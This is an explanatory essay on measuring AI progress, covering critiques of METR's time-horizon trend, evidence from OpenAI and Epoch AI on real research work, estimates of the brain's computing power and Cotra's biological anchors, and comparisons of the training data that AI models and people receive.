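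The researchers compared the models by dividing the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. For most individual AI systems the improvement was within the margin of error, so the evidence that their models are better comes from the pooled results.

The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance on METR's chart as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases, but it takes much less extra ability. Even on a logarithmic scale of human time, then, equal steps don't always represent equal differences in difficulty. The revised horizons differ most from METR's for systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fall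 outside METR's original confidence intervals.

METR's published horizons are less affected than this suggests. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability, *α*, these matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons. Because METR's straight line ignores the flat stretch, its figures in minutes may be closer to a measure of ability than of time. The flat stretch is therefore unlikely to have caused the 2024 bend in METR's published trend. This doesn't settle Lewis's objection, because *α* also depends on an assumption that all tasks have the same slope.

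Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue beyond 30 hours, where METR's January suite ends. If the curve flattens again past that point, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little gain in ability, and if it steepens, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

### Natural units and testable forecasts

People who buy or plan work have good reasons to count in hours. An employer who can hand over eight-hour tasks to AI instead of four-hour ones has gained something definite, whatever has happened to capability in general. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues, much as Lewis does, that the designers of most benchmarks influence which gains look large by choosing the tasks. But Lizka is less concerned about measures that estimate a real quantity, including the time AI saves people, the profits AI agents earn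 and METR's horizons.

Lewis agrees that money is the least bad measure, because the price people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them. But horizons are only loosely related to value. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways. OpenAI also found that the price of a programming job on its SWE-Lancer benchmark didn't predict whether models could do it.

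Another reply is that METR found similar exponential trends outside software. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The exponential is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one test suite. This doesn't refute Lewis, however, because if the time humans need rises exponentially with difficulty in every field, steady progress would make horizons grow exponentially in all of them.

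Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. Mercury and alcohol don't expand evenly, so thermometers that used them gave different readings, until thermodynamics supplied a scale that depended on neither liquid. Lewis thinks a theory of AI capability might one day supply a similar scale, but that this will be harder because measures of AI differ in the whole shape of their curves, while the thermometers differed only by small distortions.

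Forecasters don't need a true scale of capability if they name the measure they are predicting, because anyone can then check the forecast against that measure. The horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of work, on the same date whether it is plotted in hours, as a logarithm or on any other scale. METR's original trend put that date in 2030. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026, it would reach 167 hours in about September 2027, although the 27-hour figure comes from a different suite of tasks than the original trend.

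Even after a measure is chosen, more than one curve can fit the data. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data and found that four curves fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. If horizons keep growing exponentially, they reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 (95% interval). If growth speeds up along a quadratic curve, the interval is July 2028 to March 2032. Lewis adds that such forecasts require deciding which horizon matters, and that decision needs evidence about real work.

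## Do the growth rates hold outside benchmarks?

A time horizon measures how well AI does METR's tasks, which are self-contained, mostly about software and easy for a program to mark. Most paid work is messier, and AI does worse at it. Its ability at real work could still be growing as fast as on the benchmark, but with a lag, if it is always worse by the same factor. If that factor keeps growing, ability at real work is rising more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

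### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues listed the main differences between their benchmark tasks and real work in their original paper. A program scores every task, so the goal has to be clear. The model never has to work with or compete against anyone, rarely has to save a limited resource and can usually recover from a mistake. The task environment changes only when the model acts. The tasks need little background knowledge, so METR compares them to the work of a new hire or a freelancer.

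Automatic scoring also misses standards that no test covers, such as whether code is easy for others to read and build on. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Slow feedback is the best reason to expect a widening gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so reinforcement learning could improve performance on automatically checked tasks faster than on other tasks.

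In *Against the METR graph*, the harshest critique of the chart, Nathan Witkin notes that Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and that no model they tested passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The, complaint is fair about how capable the models looked. But Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier half and on the rest, which suggests a constant gap. Even the messier tasks were clean enough for a program to score, so they are limited evidence about ordinary jobs.

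Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could match to METR's suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. If newer models have memorised more of this material, growth would look faster than it is. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the suite that take one to four hours, the range that leading models moved through in 2025. Many of these are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which developers have reasons to train for regardless of the benchmark, and solving one or two more tasks would noticeably raise a model's horizon.

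METR's human completion times have also drawn criticism. METR recruited mainly through its staff's professional networks, got about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most people could not expect to win. Witkin argues that the resulting errors affect the estimated growth rate. Specialists might do the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but save little time on the shortest ones. In that case, METR overstated the length of the long tasks, and the true doubling time is longer than it estimated.

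One of Witkin's own examples suggests the reverse. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that takes five minutes on every task, the actual work in a ten-minute task takes only five minutes, while an eight-hour task hardly changes. The gap between them then grows from 5.6 doublings to 6.6, which makes the true doubling time 15% shorter. The two biases may partly cancel, but nobody has measured both.

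METR didn't comment on Witkin's article before publication, but it already accepts several of the criticisms on its website. It says that the human times are probably too long, that the tasks are cleaner than paid work, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. In a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a METR researcher defended the trend by replacing the S-shaped success curve with a different one and still finding exponential growth. Another commenter used a method that assumes no particular curve and got a similar trend with wider error bars. The exponential trend on METR's tasks therefore looks solid, but it's unclear how far it extends to other work.

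### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Better evidence comes from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. A single time horizon for "research" would hide most of that difference.

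According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. METR's agents get no such help, so OpenAI's unaided figure is the right one to compare with a time horizon.

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents and presumably keep back those they expect an agent to botch, so 46% is probably too high for research work as a whole. The trend, however, can understate improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents get better. Suppose agents pass 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and 90% of the tasks they get are easy. Their overall success rate is 56%. If they improve to 70% and 35%, and researchers respond by making half the tasks hard, the overall rate drops to 52.5%. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) describes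 agents taking on increasingly complex tasks. But staff may also have learned to write better instructions, which would raise the success rate without any change in the models.

### Work that people have to grade

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Both can be true only if a model could clear the bar without designing a useful evaluation.

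That is progress, but it can't be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows how many steps separate the two grades, or how many more separate the second from a design that METR would use. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test, built from tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to find the context they need and use the same kinds of tools as employees, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to people. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average.

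A month later, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after a first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by people.

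The apparent rate of progress here depends on how the tasks are scored. Every model got zero under pass-or-fail scoring, so a time horizon fitted to those results would also be zero. Yet Claude's marks rose from 65% to 82% between versions, if Epoch kept the tasks and grading the same. Pass-or-fail scores can stay at zero through a long period of improvement and then rise quickly once models reach the passing mark, so repeated failures are poor evidence of slow growth.

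### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google see in their own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, both at 80% success. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the extrapolation instead uses the best models available on 1 September, it gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

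The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, not from METR's measurements, and it looks much too high. In November, METR's tests of public models gave horizons of up to 27 hours at *50%* success. Horizons at 80% have usually been four to six times shorter, which would make the longest about five to seven hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's figure of 33 is therefore believable, but 133 is mostly the result of a bad extrapolation.

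The 80% threshold makes the gap look larger, because some of the tasks that staff hand over are probably impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. For example, if 15% of tasks were impossible, a model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, that happens at a task length of 7.5 minutes, a quarter of the original 80% horizon. The 50% horizon would fall only from 120 minutes to 84. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. Critics have raised this objection with Naam.

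Variation in difficulty could similarly shrink the gap. Jonas Moss's reanalysis estimated that it makes METR's own 80% horizons about ten times too high. If so, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold.

The gap also looks smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is around 2.8 hours. A curve like METR's through those two points crosses 50% at a little over two hours, about a thirteenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR's best result may belong to another company's model. Naam had little data from Anthropic, and some critics think Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI and Google.

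### Is the gap constant or widening?

Suppose METR's 80% horizon is now 6.6 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, while the horizon for real work is 33 times shorter. The table shows what happens if that gap stays the same, and if it doubles every year.

| Months from now | METR's tasks | Real work, constant gap | Real work, gap doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
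| 12 | 67 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 24 | 670 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| 36 | 6,760 hours | 205 hours | 26 hours |

If the gap stays at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real-work horizons lag benchmark horizons by 18 months and grow at the same rate. METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 was 25 minutes in August 2025, so OpenAI's 12 minutes would have been normal for a leading model earlier that year, which fits a lag of about 18 months. If the gap doubles every year, real-work horizons still grow exponentially, but they double every 5.1 months instead of every 3.6. After three years, they are an eighth as long as they would be with a constant gap.

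Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Four months is a short period for such a claim. At METR's latest rate, horizons would grow by a factor of only about 2.2 in that time, and a shift towards harder tasks could hide much of that growth.

OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks give a different impression. Over the seven months from March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46%, and the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85. The growth in the 50% horizon depends on how steeply success fell with task length in March. If it fell as gradually as in October, the horizon grew sixfold, from about 21 minutes to 129, and doubled every 2.7 months. If it fell more steeply, with a slope of 1 in METR's formula, the horizon grew from 51 minutes to 129 and doubled every 5.2 months. METR's doubling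 time of 3.6 months lies between these two estimates.

The second case could also explain what Naam saw. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would have been about 13 minutes in March, barely longer than the 12 minutes in October, even though the 50% horizon had grown two and a half times. Agents would have become much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones.

There is good evidence that AI does much worse on real research work than on METR's tasks, but only weak evidence that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures are compatible with a constant gap at the 50% success threshold. Growth may well be slower at the 80% threshold, which many employers care about more.

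## How much computing does a brain do, and how do AI systems compare?

A brain doesn't do arithmetic on stored numbers, so nobody can measure its FLOP/s directly. Carlsmith instead estimated what computing speed would be enough for any mental task a person can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, comparing brain regions with programs that do similar work, applying a physical limit on energy, and estimating how much information the brain moves around. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These figures cover running the software, including any learning it does while running, but not the computing needed to create it.

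### Counting spikes

Carlsmith relies most on modelling the brain's mechanisms. The core of the calculation is a multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, because that takes a single addition. The upper figure of 100 allows for more detailed calculations. For example, one published model uses 40 FLOP to calculate how a synapse's electrical effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds.

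Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but each spike uses energy, which limits the average rate. A 2003 calculation based on energy use put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second. By the same calculation, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings suggest higher rates, partly because electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss those that rarely fire.

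Much of the disagreement between older estimates comes from different assumptions about how often neurons fire. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17 operations a second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15. Robert Freitas had used 10^10 neurons, 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes a second. He then divided by 64, because supercomputers work on 64-bit numbers, and got about 10^12. All these estimates use the same basic approach, so a flaw in it would make all of them wrong.

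A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. A very simple model needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about a million. For 10^11 neurons, that again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within the same range. He thinks other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, add little because they are slower or less precisely targeted. He bases this mainly on what neuroscientists treat as important, and he admits their focus may partly reflect what they can measure.

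The result depends heavily on counting operations only when a spike arrives. Updating every synapse once a millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a similarly high estimate, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, because it uses the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. It multiplies that rate by 86 billion neurons and by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike. At one spike a second, the same formula gives 9 × 10^13 to 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range.

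### How much can one neuron compute?

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input. Simple models just add up the inputs, but real dendrites can combine them in more complicated ways and produce their own spikes.

In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. Carlsmith calculates that running such a network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, and when it was removed from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

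Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that the brain needs this much. The researchers themselves thought a smaller network might do the same job. They were also predicting the neuron's voltage and the timing of each spike with a precision that may not matter for thinking. And a system that takes a lot of computing to predict, such as a hurricane, doesn't necessarily do much useful computing itself. As a better test, the researchers proposed teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits.

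The shape of dendrites may also limit how much computation they add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each more complex operation takes 10. A neuron without dendrites then needs 1,010 FLOP per update. Grouping the inputs into ten branches, each with its own complex operation, raises the total only to 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

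That argument is weaker if the model counts only spikes. With 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average, and processing it takes 1 FLOP. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond would add 1,000 FLOP. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

The uncertainty was just as large six years later. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, but says there is no "canonical answer" and that including dendrites would raise the figure by orders of magnitude. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists similar problems but adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, so it doesn't independently support that estimate.

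### Programs that do part of the brain's job

Another method is to find a program that does the work of one part of the brain and scale up the computing it needs to the size of the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second.

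However, the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the signals it sends to the brain need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Part of the huge gap between this estimate and Moravec's may exist because he considered the computing needed to do the retina's job, while the networks reproduce its cells' output.

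In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a summary of his work, Carlsmith makes a similar estimate from vision:

1. An image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s.
2. Fully human performance might take 100 times as much, or 10^12.
3. The visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons. If it spends 1% of its capacity on this task, the task uses 0.01–0.1% of the brain.
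4. Dividing 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Carlsmith calls the 100 and the 1% "very made-up", and other plausible values give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The visual cortex also does much more than sort pictures. In mice, for example, its activity reflects the animal's own movements. The estimate therefore only weakly supports his main range.

### The physical limit

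Physics sets a limit that doesn't depend on how neurons work. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 K, the minimum is 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. The brain uses 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20 / (3 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits a second.

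If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer running on the same power as the brain could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10^21 if each FLOP erases eight bits, and to about 10^19 if the computer uses today's multiplier circuit designs. Anders Sandberg published a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, apparently because he used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm.

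This limit applies to standard computer operations, and the brain may not work that way. In theory, a machine can do arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, so the number of FLOP needed to imitate a brain could exceed the number of bits the brain erases. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOP a computer would need to match it, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

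### Moving information around

AI Impacts based another estimate on how fast the brain moves data between its parts. It measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the speed at which a machine follows links through a large random network. If each spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain's speed is 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

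That ratio reflects how engineers build computers, and it has been changing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled while the speed of connections between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. Newer machines would therefore probably give a higher estimate for the same brain. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100, a 2017 AI chip, and found the brain no better, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate and gives them little weight.

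### Why brain emulation needs so much more

Estimates of the computing needed are much higher for reproducing how the brain works than for matching what it can do. An emulation copies the brain's internal processes at a chosen level of detail. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed for emulation at several levels.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Network of spiking neurons | 10^18 |
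| Detailed electrical activity in neurons | 10^22 |
| Chemical concentrations in cells | 10^25 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the level of detail needed to emulate a brain to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. But simulating details can take a lot of computing power even if those details do no useful computing themselves. A commenter on AI Impacts' page points out that simulating a few thousand molecules takes a powerful computer, although the molecules compute no more than a simple processor from the 1970s.

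Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which biological details matter. They estimated the requirements for two fairly simple kinds of emulation and found that the largest AI clusters could probably run either for a human brain. Neither kind includes long-term changes to synapses, so the emulated brain couldn't form new memories. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive, the choice that keeps Carlsmith's estimate low, would reduce the computation needed by a few orders of magnitude.

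### Chips and running models

The company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues put its theoretical peak at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 10^15 per chip, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. If the brain instead needs 10^17 FLOP/s, it equals 100 H100s, and if it needs 10^21, it equals ten of these clusters.

Computers compare less favourably with the brain on memory than on processing speed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain stores about 10^15 bytes. The supercomputer El Capitan does 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has 5.4 × 10^15 bytes of memory. By Carlsmith's central estimate, it can do as much computing as 1,740 brains, but by the storage estimate it has only enough memory for about five.

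The leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but running one takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. People speak about 2.5 words a second, or 3.3 tokens. The table compares that pace with 100 tokens a second for two real models and a hypothetical larger one.

| Active parameters | FLOP/s at speaking pace | FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (Qwen3-8B) | 5 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
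| 175 billion (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 1.2 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^13 |
| 1 trillion (imaginary) | 7 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^14 |

The largest figure is a fifth of Carlsmith's central estimate, but 20 times the bottom of his range. The approximation leaves out some of the computing needed to handle long texts. Even so, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, one copy of a language model probably uses less computing than a brain, though a company may run many copies on one problem.

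Models also look small when their parameters are compared with synapses, since a trillion parameters is a hundredth to a thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain. The gap in storage is narrower. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, while a parameter often takes 16. On those figures, the brain's synapses hold about 30 to 300 times as much as a trillion-parameter model. Synapses and parameters also differ in how often they are used. A typical synapse receives a spike at most about once a second, while a model uses every active parameter for every token.

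### A lifetime of computing

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

AI training passed the central estimate of a human brain's lifetime computing years ago. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or a third of that estimate. Training Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, took 1.7 times the estimate.

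Growth rates give a rough size for the largest recent training runs. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute growing fivefold a year since 2020, while Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, uses 3.6-fold. Starting from GPT-3, those rates imply runs of 2 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2025 and 7 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year later. The 2026 figures equal about 700 to 5,000 lifetimes of brain computation if the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, 7 to 50 if it does 10^17, and far less than one if it does 10^21.

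These ratios make AI training look more wasteful than it is, because each person has to learn separately, while a company can train a model once and run many copies. If a million people use a model that took 5,000 lifetimes of computing to train, each user's share is two months.

### The biological anchors

The lifetime figure became well known through *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a forecast made for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six quantities from biology as starting points, or anchors. The table gives the median training compute for each, assuming 2020 methods.

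| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10^38 |
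| Evolution | Computing by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The neural-network and genome anchors use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

*F* is the computing the model does per second of experience, and *H* is the number of seconds it takes to tell whether the model did well. Cotra calls *H* the effective horizon, which is different from METR's time horizon. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and *α* describe how much more data a larger model needs. For the neural-network anchors, Cotra set *F* at about 10^16, ten times the brain's speed, and *P* at about 3 × 10^14. She was most uncertain about the horizon. Making it a thousand times longer increases the computing needed for training about a thousandfold.

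The genome anchor assumes a model that matches the brain's speed but has only 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

Cotra estimated the computation done over the course of evolution by multiplying about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^25 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at any one time. She intended the result as an upper limit, but Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that it covers only the animals' neurons. Repeating evolution on a computer would also mean simulating the world the animals lived in, which could take many orders of magnitude more computation.

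The lifetime anchor's median is far above 10^24 because Cotra didn't expect AI training to be as efficient as human learning. Existing models needed more data than a person, and babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution. People's inventions also tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. So she multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000. She then raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28, because companies could already have afforded many of the smaller amounts of computing in her range and had not produced transformative AI. The French AI safety centre CeSIA notes that she gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

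### What happened when training passed the lifetime anchor

At the growth rates above, the largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP in about 2021, but they did not produce an AI with an adult's abilities. Even GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of only a few minutes. As Cotra had expected, a lifetime of brain computing was not enough to train such an AI with the methods of the time. The brain may learn more efficiently, do more than 10^15 FLOP/s or start with more built-in knowledge, but this evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

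Cotra's adjusted median of 10^28 FLOP assumes 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to count better algorithms as well as more computing. Astral Codex Ten puts the combined growth at 10.7-fold a year, and the estimates of Ho and colleagues imply about 30-fold. At those rates, six years of growth from GPT-3 gives the equivalent of between 5 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods. The largest training runs have therefore probably passed even the adjusted lifetime anchor, and may have reached the short-horizon one. AI now speeds up research at the companies that build it, but in November 2026 no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on any task. This doesn't refute the anchor, because Cotra's figure was a median, and her estimate allowed for the possibility that transformative AI would need far more computing.

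Growth rates mattered more than the choice of anchor. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten now considers about twenty years too late. The main error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year, based mostly on one paper about image classifiers, but which was actually about 200%. Growth of eleven orders of magnitude takes about 20 years at the expected combined rate of 3.6-fold a year, but less than 11 years at 10.7-fold. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing moves the date by only about three years at the faster rate, if the training requirement changes in proportion.

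## How much more data do AI systems need than people?

A leading language model trains on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel concludes that people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way than models do. Others think most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons.

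### Counting the words

Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words at Patel's rate. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times Patel's figure of 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is 180,000 times Patel's figure. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which would require nearly 200 trillion tokens.

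Patel's rate is probably high. It amounts to almost 12 million words a year, close to the upper limit of 30–40 million words by age three in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same 2017 research and gets 100 million to 1 billion by age 13. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would still have received about 7,500 times as many words as a child who received a billion.

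These ratios compare how much text people and models get, not how much they need. A leading model also ends up with knowledge that no single person has, so a fair test of sample efficiency has to compare how much data each needs to learn the same skill.

Driving comes closer to such a test. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, according to Patel, or in less than 100, according to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025). Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, which is 8 million hours at 25 miles an hour, or 400,000 times the teenager's 20 hours. Patel argues that the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times) if the teenager's first 16 years count as training. But those years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so Waymo's total is only about 90 times as large. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its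 software, which at the same speed is over 4,000 times the teenager's waking hours and fits Patel's range.

Mileage is a rough measure, because companies don't need to train on every mile and also train in simulation. The software must also fit on a computer in the car, which limits the model's size, and small models need more data than large ones. Better evidence of a gap than any ratio of miles is that nobody can yet give a general learning system 16 years of video, games and books and then teach it to drive in 20 hours.

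### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits models' training data to roughly the amount of language a child gets. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. A common test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

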